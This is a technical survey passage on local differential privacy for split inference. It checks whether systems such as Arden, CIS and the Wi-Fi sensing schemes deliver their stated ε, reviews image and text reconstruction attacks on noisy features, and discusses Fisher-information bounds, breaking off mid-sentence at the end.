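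Another response is to accept a large ε and argue that it still stops realistic attacks. Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, make this case for attackers who know little about a person's data in advance. They prove that if an attacker's chance of a close reconstruction is at most p before seeing the message, it is at most e^ε · p afterwards. An attacker trying to reconstruct an unfamiliar image might start with a chance of 1 in 10^20. After seeing the message, that chance is at most about 2 in 10^16 at ε = 10 and still below 0.3% at ε = 40.

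This argument is sound, but the protection it establishes is weaker than it may seem. It requires δ = 0, so it doesn't directly cover Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the attacker knows little beforehand, but the operator of a server connected to a fixed camera may already know what the room looks like and who lives there. An attacker who only wants to know whether someone is at home starts with about a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and at ε = 10 the bound gives almost no protection against that question. Bhowmick and colleagues limit the argument to curious onlookers, such as a company's employees, and hold that essentially only a small ε protects against a powerful outside adversary.

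## How do the systems built for images and sensors work, and do they deliver the ε they state?

Since 2018, several teams have built systems that add noise to features on a phone or sensor. They report much higher accuracy than the last section's figures for noisy features suggest. The best-known systems are this accurate because they add far less noise than their stated ε requires. Their accuracy measurements may be sound, but their privacy guarantee is much weaker than the papers state.

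### Arden

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced Arden in *Not Just Privacy*. To their knowledge, it was the first system to give inference a provable differential privacy guarantee. The phone runs three layers from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. These layers stay the same for every task, so the owner can upgrade the server's part of the network without updating the phones.

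In Arden, the phone first sets a share μ of the input's numbers to zero, either at random positions or at positions the user considers sensitive. It runs its layers on the result and then clips the features. If the largest absolute value among them exceeds a bound B, the phone scales all the features down by the same factor so that the largest absolute value equals B. Wang and colleagues suggest setting B to the median of this largest value over the training data, so about half of all inputs would be clipped. Finally, the phone adds separate Laplace noise to each feature and sends the noisy features.

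A network trained on clean features performs poorly on features with this noise, so the server retrains its layers on public data of the same kind. The training combines the error on clean features, the error on features with random noise, and the error on noisy features after the server has made the small change that increases it most. Training can't cover every pattern of noise a phone might draw, so the server uses the third error to train on the most damaging patterns close to the ones sampled.

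The table gives accuracy in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and cars. The last two columns show results for typing patterns and movement readings from a phone app that predicts its user's mood.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Typing | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data sent to the server | 98.21 | 93.24 | 87.42 | 85.45 | 82.36 |
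| Phone layers, no noise | 97.44 | 91.18 | 83.18 | 84.09 | 81.44 |
| Noise, ordinary training | 50.17 | 40.93 | 32.73 | 60.20 | 57.19 |
| Noise, noisy training | 98.16 | 90.02 | 79.52 | 83.55 | 80.05 |
| Stated ε | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Noisy training recovers almost all the accuracy lost to noise. On CIFAR-10, the fixed phone layers lower accuracy by about four points, and the noise lowers it by less than four more. However, the server becomes specialised to noisy input, and accuracy was unexpectedly low when Wang and colleagues switched the noise off after noisy training.

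A later replication, *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference*, did not reproduce Arden's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It follows Arden's noise rule exactly and uses the same three-layer split, but adds a normalization step. On SVHN it reports 88.7% accuracy at ε = 5, roughly in line with Arden. On CIFAR-10 it finds almost no useful accuracy below ε = 50 and only 69.8% at ε = 200, compared with 84.5% without noise. Arden reported 79.52% at a stated ε of 3.5. The cause of this gap is unclear.

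### What Arden's noise guarantees

When the phone adds the noise after its last layer, as in the reported results, Arden's formula is

ε = ln((1 − μ) · e^(2B/b) + μ)

where b is the scale of the Laplace noise. The MNIST setting blanks 10% of the input, and its stated ε of 0.7 implies that 2B/b is about 0.75. The noise scale is then about 2.7 times the largest value a feature can have, which sounds like a lot.

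The proof starts from a function that outputs a single number between −B and B. Two such numbers differ by at most 2B, so Laplace noise of scale b gives ε = 2B/b. This is correct for one number, but Wang and colleagues apply it to the whole list of d features. The list's L1 sensitivity is 2Bd, as explained in the section on noise, so the noise should be d times as large.

In the replication's description of the network, three layers produce 64 grids of 32 by 32, or 65,536 features. For CIFAR-10, the stated ε of 3.5 corresponds to about 3.6 per feature before blanking, so the smallest ε that the Laplace argument can prove for the whole list is about 236,000. The true value may be much lower, because no two real pictures are likely to push every feature to opposite extremes. Without a proof, it could be almost anything, but Arden's own results show that it isn't 3.5 for whole pictures.

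On all three datasets, Arden reports higher accuracy than its stated ε would permit if the guarantee covered any two inputs. At ε = 0.7, the ceiling for such a guarantee is 18.3% on ten balanced classes, and Arden reports 98.16% on MNIST. At the ε stated for SVHN, the ceiling is 81.8% and Arden reports 90.02%. At the ε stated for CIFAR-10, the ceiling is 78.6% and Arden reports 79.52%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it, because the ceiling applies exactly to a test set with equal numbers in each class and Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs.

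The server can do this well because it receives many noisy features together. Suppose two feature lists differ by a tenth of B in each of 65,536 places, and the phone adds the noise from the MNIST setting. Each number on its own is nearly useless, since the standard deviation of the noise is more than 37 times the difference. Combined over the whole list, the differences come to almost seven standard deviations, and a server that has both original lists for comparison can tell which one was sent more than 99.9% of the time. A whole-input ε of 0.7 would limit its accuracy to 67%. Noisy training teaches the server to combine features this way.

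Arden's claim also covers only adjacent inputs, which Wang and colleagues define as inputs that differ in one data item. They leave the meaning of "item" to the application. Their example for text is a run of five words. For pictures, Arden blanks individual numbers, which suggests that an item is a pixel or one of its colour values. If so, exceeding the ceiling doesn't contradict the claim, because the ceiling applies only if a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 are adjacent. But the guarantee for a whole picture would then be very weak, because a one-pixel ε of 0.7 adds up to about 549 across the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

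Even the one-pixel claim lacks a proof, because one pixel affects many features. If each layer uses 3-by-3 filters, a pixel in the middle of the picture affects a 7-by-7 patch in each of the 64 grids, or 3,136 features. The clipping can spread the effect further because it divides all features by the same number, so a pixel that changes the largest feature can change every other one.

Blanking has little effect on ε. With it, a single differing item reaches the network with probability 1 − μ, which lowers ε from 0.75 to 0.7 in the MNIST setting. If two pictures differ everywhere, nine-tenths of the differences remain after blanking, so the benefit disappears.

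In Arden, the phone can also add noise at an earlier layer and run its remaining layers on the noisy numbers. The formula then divides the exponent by a factor Λ, which measures how strongly those remaining layers amplify small changes. This can't be right in general, because if the remaining layers multiply everything by ten, the formula gives a stronger guarantee even though the server can divide by ten and recover the original noisy numbers. The derivation also assumes that the noise is much smaller than the features, which is false in the MNIST setting.

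### CIS

Wang, Chen and Wang built a system called CIS (Collaborative Inference Shield), described in *Privacy-Preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022). It chooses the split point according to the speed of the network connection. The device clips each channel, or grid of features, separately so that its largest value is at most C, and adds more noise to channels that seem to carry less information.

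CIS measures information by rank, which is the largest number of rows in a grid such that none can be built by adding up multiples of the others. A blank or repetitive grid has a low rank. Before deployment, the designer averages each channel's rank over about 500 images and divides the privacy budget in proportion. For example, with a total ε of 10 and two channels of ranks 30 and 10, the first gets 7.5 and the second 2.5, so the second receives three times as much noise. Because the ranks come from earlier images, the noise levels reveal nothing about the user's picture.

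On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 82.64% accuracy near ε = 10, against 56.56% with uniform noise and 86.69% without protection. (They attribute the 86.69% to the uniform scheme, evidently by mistake, since the same sentence gives 56.56% for that scheme.) Raising ε further doesn't bring accuracy up to the unprotected level, and they attribute the remaining gap to clipping.

The gain over uniform noise is hard to interpret. The uniform scheme, from *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference*, adds noise of scale 2B/ε to every feature. CIS uses 2C/εᵢ, where εᵢ is channel i's share of the budget. If both follow their published formulas and the clipping bounds B and C are similar, CIS adds more noise to every channel at the same stated ε and should do worse.

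The CIS paper defines sensitivity correctly, in the L1 norm, but doesn't apply that definition in its proof. For one channel, the proof multiplies the probability ratios of all the numbers in the grid, which gives an exponent of at most εᵢ times the L1 distance between the two clipped grids, divided by 2C. The next line replaces the L1 distance with 2C, but 2C limits the change in only one number, not the whole grid. The provable privacy loss is therefore the stated loss multiplied by the number of values in the grid, which is 256 for a 16-by-16 grid and 1,024 for a 32-by-32 grid. A stated ε of 10 becomes 2,560 or 10,240. The number of channels doesn't increase this factor, because CIS divides its budget among them.

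A calculation with correctly scaled noise reveals this error, but the ceiling doesn't, because it allows 99.96% accuracy on ten classes at ε = 10. Suppose there are only 1,024 features in total, and the server must choose between two known lists that differ by the full 2C in every place. With Laplace noise that satisfies ε = 10, the best possible server is right about 56% of the time. Real pictures of ten kinds of object are far harder to separate, so a server could not reach 82.64% accuracy with that noise.

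### The same mistake elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published a correction to Arden or CIS. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe Arden's clipping in their survey without questioning it, and both the replication and CIS adopted Arden's estimate of sensitivity.

In research on text, however, *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) criticizes the same error in a 2020 paper by Lyu and colleagues and in a 2021 paper by Plant and colleagues that reproduced it. Both papers rescale a text's features so that each lies between 0 and 1, and then take the L1 sensitivity to be 1. But the lists (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in all D places, so the L1 distance between them is D. The correct ε is therefore D times the stated one, which the 2022 paper says leaves "essentially void privacy guarantees". Its own method divides each feature list by its L1 norm, which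 keeps the sensitivity at 2, so Laplace noise of scale 2/ε on each feature is enough.

A later design for training split networks also gets this step right. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (2023) describes a method that keeps only the K largest features and clips each to the range from 0 to C. When two inputs have no kept features in common, their lists can differ by up to 2KC in the L1 norm, which is the sensitivity the method uses. Keeping fewer features therefore reduces the noise on each one.

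Errors of this type also occur in code. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audits an implementation of a method for training models privately. The implementation had divided the sensitivity by the batch size, so its noise was too small by the same factor. The paper notes that other implementations had made very similar mistakes. An audit compares what an attacker achieves with what the stated ε permits. A designer of a split-inference system can start with a crude version that needs no attack, by checking whether the system's own accuracy is above the ceiling.

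### Wi-Fi sensing

Wi-Fi signals change as people move around a room, and software can use the changes to recognise activities, follow body poses or measure breathing. The signals can also show who is in the room. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to protect these signals before a device shares them.

The device turns a few seconds of signal into a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of each frequency at each moment. It clips the numbers to an L2 norm of at most C and divides the grid into blocks. A model on the device calculates how strongly each block affects the task, and the device adds less Gaussian noise to the blocks that matter more. The experiments turn each window of signal into 256 numbers by default.

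The main test used recordings of up to five people, from a group of six, performing nine activities. Activity labels were 89.7% accurate without noise. With adaptive noise, accuracy was 83.5% at ε = 0.5, 86.3% at ε = 1 and 87.8% at ε = 2. With uniform noise, it was 78.6%, 82.4% and 85.7%. On a breathing task at ε = 1, the average error in the breathing rate rose from 0.92 to 1.18 breaths a minute with adaptive noise, and to 1.62 with uniform noise.

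Yilmaz and colleagues use the correct sensitivity, 2C. They even apply it to each block separately, which errs on the safe side.

In the adaptive scheme's best-performing version, the noise added to each block depends on the block's importance, which is calculated from the private signal itself. Two neighbouring inputs therefore receive different amounts of noise, but the proof for Gaussian noise assumes that both receive the same amount. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that this could create a side channel. They limit how far the noise levels can vary and suggest using a public importance map, but their privacy accounting doesn't include the leak.

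The leak could be large. If walking led to twice as much noise in some block as sitting, the server could identify the noise level more than 99% of the time from the spread of the block's 32 numbers (the default size). At ε = 0.5, the server should be right no more than 62% of the time, even using the whole message. The importance calculation also needs the correct activity label, which a device doesn't have when it is asking the server for it. For split inference, a designer would have to use the public map or a guess at the label.

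The reported results also exceed what the stated ε allows. An attacker who tried to name the person in the room succeeded 27.1% of the time at ε = 0.5, while the ceiling for six equally likely people is 24.8%. This might come from the way recordings with several people were scored, but the activity results are harder to explain. Yilmaz and colleagues report an average F1 score, which combines missed activities and false alarms, of 0.782 over the nine activities. The inequalities behind the ceiling also limit how much more often a server can report an activity when it is present than when it is absent, so even if every recording showed five people doing five different things, the average F1 score at ε = 0.5 could not exceed about 0.71. In that case, a server could reach 0.71 by ignoring the message and reporting all nine activities every time.

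The uniform scheme also exceeds both limits, with 30.2% for identity and an F1 score of 0.728. Its noise doesn't depend on the input, so there must be a problem besides adaptive noise, either with the stated ε or with how the experiments applied it.

### Two systems from 2026

*LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) protects the picture rather than its features. The device first removes the broad areas of light and dark, which people rely on to recognise a picture, and keeps the fine detail. It then writes each pixel as 24 bits, eight for brightness and eight for each of two colour values, and applies randomized response to every bit. The bits that affect the picture most get the largest shares of the budget, so they flip least often.

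The paper states openly that its unit of protection is the pixel, and its proof gives an ε for each one. But Cao and colleagues then use the same ε to limit how often an attacker can correctly tell whether two whole pictures show the same person. At ε = 1, their formula gives a limit of 73%. Their allocation rule gives the top brightness bit of each pixel about 16% of the budget, so at ε = 1 that bit flips 46% of the time. Suppose two known 32-by-32 pictures, after the first step, differ in that bit at every pixel. An attacker who counts how many of the 1,024 received bits match each picture would identify the one that was sent about 99% of the time.

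The per-pixel figure also needs adjusting. The first step subtracts the average of each 2-by-2 block from its four pixels, so changing one original pixel can change all four. The guarantee for two pictures that differ in one original pixel is therefore 4ε, not ε. The benchmark table in *LDP-Slicing* compares this pixel-level method with one that protects blocks and another that protects features, so the same ε represents a different guarantee for each method.

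The second system, described by Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, calibrates its noise correctly. Many changes to a classifier's features, however large, don't affect its answer because they don't move the features towards a boundary between classes. The system is designed to put most of its noise in the directions of those changes.

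The method uses a public model and public data to rank directions in the feature space by importance. For many example inputs, it calculates how much each small change in the features would alter the model's output, then combines the results into a single ranking. The device enlarges its features along the important directions and shrinks them along the others. It then clips the whole feature vector and adds ordinary noise, scaled to the greatest distance between any two clipped vectors. The server or the device then reverses the stretching, which shrinks both the signal and the noise along the important directions and enlarges both along the others.

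The guarantee holds because every step that uses the private data comes before the noise or is part of adding it. The stretching is the same for all inputs, so any two pictures receive noise from the same distribution, unlike in the Wi-Fi scheme. Reversing the stretching afterward is post-processing, which does not weaken the guarantee. If the device computes the features itself, a guarantee for any two feature lists also covers any two pictures.

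Ha and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificially degraded pictures, using the strongest brightness change. At ε = 7.5, it raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points with Laplace noise and about 20 points with variants of PrivUnit, a mechanism that sends a random direction biased towards the true one. The method doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but the guarantee at ε = 7.5 is already weak, since it lets a 50% suspicion rise to more than 99.9%. The method also depends on the public model. If the server's real task relied on directions that the public model ignores, the reshaping would put the most noise in those directions.

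## Does the noise stop the server from reconstructing the input?

The noise in Arden and CIS is too weak to justify the ε given in their papers, but it might still prevent the server from reconstructing the input. Researchers test this by attacking the noisy features and looking at what they recover.

### How an attacker rebuilds a picture

One method is a search. The attacker knows the device's layers, H, and has the message z. Starting from a blank or random picture x, the attacker computes H(x), measures how far it is from z, and adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the gap. After thousands of steps, the features of x are close to z. However, many pictures can have nearly the same features, and some of them look like static. The attacker therefore also penalises pictures that look unnatural. *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference*, by Ryu,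 Zheng and colleagues, uses a search of this kind from He and colleagues, which minimises

‖H(x) − z‖₂² + λ · TV(x)

The total variation TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is small for smooth pictures. The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts.

The other method is to train a network, called an inverter, that runs the device's layers backwards. The attacker passes many public pictures through those layers and trains the inverter to produce each picture from its features. The inverter can then reconstruct a picture from any message in one pass. This also works when the attacker doesn't know the layers' parameters.

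### What the usual scores measure

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the original and the reconstruction, which often range from 0 to 255. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE in decibels, as 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE). The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures' brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark, and equals 1 when they are identical. A low MSE, a high PSNR or a high SSIM means a close reconstruction.

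None of these scores measures whether anyone could recognise the picture. Brightening every pixel of a face by 40 levels gives an MSE of 1,600 and a PSNR of only 16 decibels, but the face is as easy to recognise as before. Blurring just the eyes and mouth could give a much better score while hiding who the person is.

For a single picture, PSNR also gives no information beyond MSE, because it is calculated from MSE on a logarithmic scale. Ryu and colleagues found that MSE fell as ε rose while PSNR barely changed, and concluded that PSNR was unsuitable for this purpose. The logarithmic scale probably explains much of the difference, since reducing MSE by a fifth raises PSNR by only about 1 decibel.

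Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared such scores with human judgement. They attacked 14 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and asked five people to identify what each reconstruction showed. They ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, using the people's answers and then each score. For SSIM, the rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's τ) was 0.29. If there were no ties, the two rankings put a pair of classifiers in the same order only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using a separate classifier to identify the object in each reconstruction gave a correlation of 0.70. These reconstructions came from gradients, the updates computed during training, rather than from split-inference features, but studies of split inference use the same scores.

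### Arden's noise under attack

Ryu and colleagues believe they were the first to test whether differential privacy is usable in split inference against a state-of-the-art reconstruction attack. They used Arden's clipping bound B, Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε and noisy training, and ran one, two or three layers on the device.

Ryu and colleagues used four datasets, all at 32 by 32 pixels: house numbers (SVHN), ten classes of traffic sign (GTSRB), and two collections of animals and vehicles (STL-10 and CIFAR-10). They varied ε from 0.1 to 5,000. The attacker knew the device's layers exactly and used the smoothness search described above. They judged by eye whether the reconstructions revealed anything.

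| Dataset | Accuracy without noise | ε at which accuracy became useful | Largest ε judged to hide the images | Average accuracy loss at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0% | 5 | 200 | 0.476% |
| GTSRB | 93.6% | 10 | 200 | 2.066% |
| STL-10 | 68.1% | 10 | 500 | 5.021% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7% | 50 | 500 | 12.454% |

On every dataset there was a range of ε in which the server gave useful answers and the search failed. The losses are percentages of the original accuracy, averaged over the three split points, so the loss on CIFAR-10 is about ten percentage points. For SVHN and GTSRB, the averages don't match the paper's results for the individual split points at ε = 200, which average 0.918% and 2.952%, but both losses are small either way.

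Ryu and colleagues suggest that noise reduces accuracy less when pictures in the same class look alike, as speed-limit signs do, than when they vary, as pictures of birds do. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, noise seems to cause little of the loss. At ε = 5,000, the noise scale is only 0.04% of the bound B, yet accuracy is about 13% below the unprotected level. Most of that loss probably comes from clipping or from retraining the server's layers.

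The calibration error described in the previous section also affects the stated values of ε. With three layers on the device and 65,536 features, a stated ε of 200 corresponds to a provable ε of about 13 million for a whole picture. The experiment therefore shows that a certain amount of noise defeated one particular attack, and the strength of this evidence depends on how good that attack was.

### What the attack left out

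At ε = 200, the noise scale is 1% of B. Noise that small relative to the brightest pixel would be barely visible in a photograph, but it probably does more damage to features, because many of them are much smaller than the largest one. With three layers on the device, the server still identified the house numbers correctly about 92% of the time. The noisy features therefore contained a good deal of information about the picture, but the search failed to turn that information into an image.

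Ryu and colleagues tested only the smoothness search, and a trained inverter might have done better. *InfoDecom* cites evidence that trained inverters produce better reconstructions than this search. The server's operator could train an inverter on noisy features, just as the server retrains its own layers to cope with noise.

Their search also does not model the noise. It looks for a picture whose features match the message, but the message is the true features plus noise, so the search may alter pixels just to fit the noise. An attacker who knows the noise distribution can calculate how large a mismatch to expect and rely more on prior knowledge of pictures when the noise is strong. For Laplace noise, the attacker should also minimise the sum of absolute differences rather than squared differences, because squaring gives too much weight to occasional large errors.

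In this search, the attacker's only prior knowledge is that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. That is true of a blurred smudge as well as a face, and it includes no information about what eyes, wheels or digits look like.

Ryu and colleagues also used a small sample, averaging the numerical scores over 100 test images and illustrating the visual results with a few examples. The main text shows only reconstructions from the three-layer split, and those from the shallower splits are in an appendix. Averages can hide a few serious leaks. On SVHN at ε = 500, some of the example pictures became recognisable while others did not. Even if someone had inspected all 100 reconstructions and recognised none, the true rate of recognisable reconstructions could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a camera sending one frame a second would produce about 2,600 recognisable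 frames a day.

### Tests with a trained inverter

Wang and colleagues tested CIS against both kinds of attack, using CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, another image-classification network. Without noise, the smoothness search recovered the pictures almost completely. With CIS's noise, the content of the recovered pictures became unclear at ε between 10 and 30. A trained inverter was less effective, and the team judged that CIS resisted it well at any ε below 500.

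On the same dataset, Ryu and colleagues had found that the images stayed hidden from the search up to ε = 500. The two systems use different networks and divide the noise differently, so a value of ε that hides images in one system may not hide them in another.

Wang and colleagues also compared CIS with the uniform noise that Ryu and colleagues used. MSE (for ε between 10 and 50) and PSNR suggested that CIS protected the pictures better, but SSIM suggested that uniform noise did. Wang and colleagues explain the SSIM result by noting that CIS adds less noise to the channels with more information, which preserves some of the picture's structure. Those channels are useful to an attacker as well as to the server.

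The attack's search gives every channel equal weight, so the noisiest channels contribute most to the mismatch. A server that has each channel's noise level could give the noisy channels less weight. Part of CIS's apparent advantage over uniform noise may therefore come from the attack's equal weighting.

The inverter also did worse than an attacker who ignored the features would, so its failure is weak evidence about what a better inverter could recover. At ε = 100, its MSE approached 20,000. Always returning a flat picture in CIFAR-10's average colour would give an MSE of about 4,000, or about 12,000 if the score adds the errors for the three colour channels together. A well-trained inverter should do no worse than this, because it can learn to ignore useless features. Wang and colleagues attribute the inverter's sensitivity to noise to overfitting to its training examples.

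*InfoDecom* tests noise against an inverter after removing the parts of a picture that people see most easily. The noise meets a weaker guarantee than LDP. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the inverter's MSE was 0.0843 with the noise and 0.0826 without it. When the designers removed so much of the picture that the server could only guess, the MSE was 0.249. In this test, the noise did almost nothing to stop the inverter, and most of the protection came from the other steps.

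### Attacks that have learned what pictures look like

Newer attacks replace the smoothness rule with a model trained on many real pictures. In August 2025, Qiu, Liu and colleagues described one in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. The attacker searches for numbers that make the generator produce a picture whose features match those the device sent. The attacker then works through the generator's internal layers, adjusting the overall appearance first and then the details, and limits each change so that the picture still looks real.

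The main test used 64-by-64 pictures of celebrities' faces. The attacker's generator learned from pictures of other people, so it had never seen the faces it was trying to recover. Without any defence, the SSIM scores were:

| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness search | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Trained inverter | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| GAN search | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |

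At the early split, the GAN search had about an eighth of the squared error of the smoothness search. This advantage depends on having a suitable generator. On varied pictures of animals and vehicles, the GAN search scored only 0.362 at the early split. A generator can also produce a convincing face of somebody else, so a realistic result doesn't prove that the attacker has identified the user.

Qiu and colleagues list Laplace noise of scale 1.0 among the defences in their setup, but they report results for only three others, none of which adds calibrated noise. We also can't calculate ε from the scale, because they give no bound on the features.

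*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, September 2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the attack adjusts the image to bring its features closer to the ones the server received. Lei and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, to attack CLIP and DINOv2, two large networks that many other systems use to process images.

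A learned prior helps most when the features alone no longer determine the picture. On a test set of 30 pictures, with all 12 layers of one version of CLIP on the device, the diffusion attack scored 0.67 on multi-scale SSIM, a measure of image similarity, compared with 0.39 for the smoothness search. With only three layers on the device, an older attack did better than the diffusion attack.

The main experiments in *DRAG* cover NoPeek, which trains the network so that its features depend less on the input; DISCO, which removes some channels; and shuffling the order of the features. They don't include added noise. The paper's only evidence about noise is indirect. It reports that GLASS, a GAN attack from 2023, produced high-quality images despite several defences, including Shredder, which learns what noise to add, but it doesn't give the strength of that noise.

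Neither of the 2025 attacks therefore has a result for noise at a known ε. They show that an attacker can recover more from clean features than the smoothness search indicates, but they don't show how much of Arden's or CIS's noise a learned prior could overcome.

### Recovering text through noise

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, May 2026) provides direct evidence for language models. It describes ActInv, an attack that tries to reconstruct a prompt from the features a device sends. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the paper's tests, the device runs the model's first five blocks and sends the resulting features. The attacker searches for embeddings that would produce those features, adjusting them for all the tokens at once, and then replaces each embedding with the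 nearest one in the model's vocabulary.

That last step helps the attacker deal with noise. The search only has to get closer to the right token's embedding than to any other, so small errors don't change which token is recovered.

Fan and Wang added Gaussian noise with variances from 0.0001 to 1 to the features of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the percentage of reconstructed tokens that were correct and the average quality of the model's answers, which another language model graded from 0 to 4.

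| Noise variance | Qwen3-0.6B: correct tokens | Qwen3-0.6B: answer quality | Falcon3-1B: correct tokens | Falcon3-1B: answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, only the strongest noise stopped the attack, and it also made the answers nearly worthless. The same noise ruined Falcon3-1B's answers but left most of the prompt readable. Reconstructing a 100-token prompt takes only 20 to 40 seconds on one high-end consumer graphics card.

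Unlike Arden, Fan and Wang did not retrain the server's layers to handle noise, so a retrained server might give better answers. They also state no clipping bound, so we can't calculate an ε for their noise. For noise with a variance of 1 to guarantee even ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001, the device would have to clip the features of the entire prompt to an L2 norm of about 1. The results are strong evidence against adding a little noise without calibrating it, but they don't test a correctly calibrated mechanism.

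### What a correct ε would add

When a defence has no proof behind it, the failure of one attack doesn't show that others will fail. In *DRAG*, the diffusion attack scored 0.08 on multi-scale SSIM against DISCO at its strongest setting. Lei and colleagues then changed the attack to ignore channels with unusually small values, which were likely to be the ones DISCO had removed, and the score rose to 0.46 against the same defence.

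Researchers can reduce this problem by designing attacks for each defence. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which protects medical images while devices and a server train a split network together, partly does this by training a separate inverter for each version of the system it compares. However, the inverters use features from only the first round of training, and the paper doesn't test attacks that adapt over several rounds.

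By the post-processing rule, a correct ε limits all these attacks at once. Suppose the server's operator has narrowed a picture down to 100 equally likely candidates. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the accuracy ceiling for any attack is 2.7%, compared with 1% for guessing. A GAN or diffusion model may give the operator a better starting list of candidates, but it can't extract more from the message than the guarantee allows. At a true ε of 200, the ceiling is practically 100%, so the user's privacy depends entirely on how skilled the attacker is.

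The difference matters more because the server can store the features. If an operator kept messages from 2022 whose noise stopped the smoothness search from reconstructing the inputs, it can now try a diffusion model on them, and the device can't add more noise to messages it has already sent. A correct ε would also limit what the diffusion model could recover.

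## If strong LDP costs too much accuracy, what weaker guarantee can be proved?

A small ε for whole pictures hides all their details, including those the server needs for its answer. Hwang and colleagues instead prove a limit on how closely anyone can rebuild the picture, without trying to hide which of two pictures the device holds. Other researchers keep the form of the LDP guarantee but apply it fully only to similar inputs, or limit how much a message reveals on average.

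### A minimum reconstruction error

Suppose a device sends one feature, equal to five times a pixel's brightness, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The server can divide the message by five to estimate the brightness with an average squared error of 1/25. If the feature were half the brightness, the error would be 4. Fisher information measures how strongly features respond to the input, relative to the noise. Here it is the reciprocal of the error, so it is 25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

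For a whole network, let J be the table of responses, whose entries give the change in one feature per unit change in one input number. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each feature, the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ². The average of its d diagonal entries, one for each input number, is the diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL). In *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022) applied dFIL to split inference and showed that an unbiased attacker, whose guesses equal the true picture when averaged over the noise, has an MSE of at least 1/dFIL.

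Real attackers are biased, because they know what pictures look like. Someone who always guesses the average picture has a limited error however much noise the device adds, so 1/dFIL can't be a minimum for that attacker. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, added a term for prior knowledge. Let F be the Fisher information matrix averaged over all pictures, and let K be a matrix that measures how tightly the distribution of pictures constrains each part of a picture. For any attacker,

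average MSE ≥ d / (Tr F + Tr K)

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. If the pixels are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, each diagonal entry of K is 1/τ². Maeng and colleagues tested this case with τ = 0.05. As they added noise, the error of an attack that used the distribution levelled off at 0.0025, which is the error of guessing the mean. The new bound held throughout, while 1/dFIL rose above the attack's error.

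The same paper reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which classifies 92.70% of pictures correctly without noise. For the last column of the table, the team trained the network with similar noise and compressed the features. They also trained the device's layers to produce strong features that respond weakly to small changes in the picture.

| Split | 1/dFIL | Accuracy, noise alone | Accuracy, all changes |
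|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.70% | 74.44% |
| Early | 100 | 10.14% | 57.97% |
| Middle | 10 | 22.11% | 91.35% |
| Middle | 100 | 12.94% | 84.27% |
| Late | 10 | 78.48% | 92.35% |
| Late | 100 | 33.54% | 87.58% |

These accuracies are far higher than LDP allows at a small ε, but the guarantee is much weaker. Maeng and colleagues describe a dFIL of 1 as nearly perfect privacy against an unbiased attacker when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, since random guessing would do as well. Suppose a device adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 directly to the 3,072 numbers of a small colour picture, which gives a dFIL of exactly 1. If the server's operator knows the device sent one of two pictures that differ by 0.1 in every number, the operator can identify the right one 99.7% of the time. LDP at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would limit the operator to 73%, but would need noise with a standard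 deviation of about 207.

The bound also applies only to the average over pictures. If the attacker recovers half the pictures perfectly and has an MSE of 0.1 on the rest, the average MSE is still 0.05. Maeng and colleagues suggest that the device could calculate dFIL for each picture and handle the ones that leak more separately.

Adapting the noise to each picture has a cost. To reach a target dFIL, the device needs

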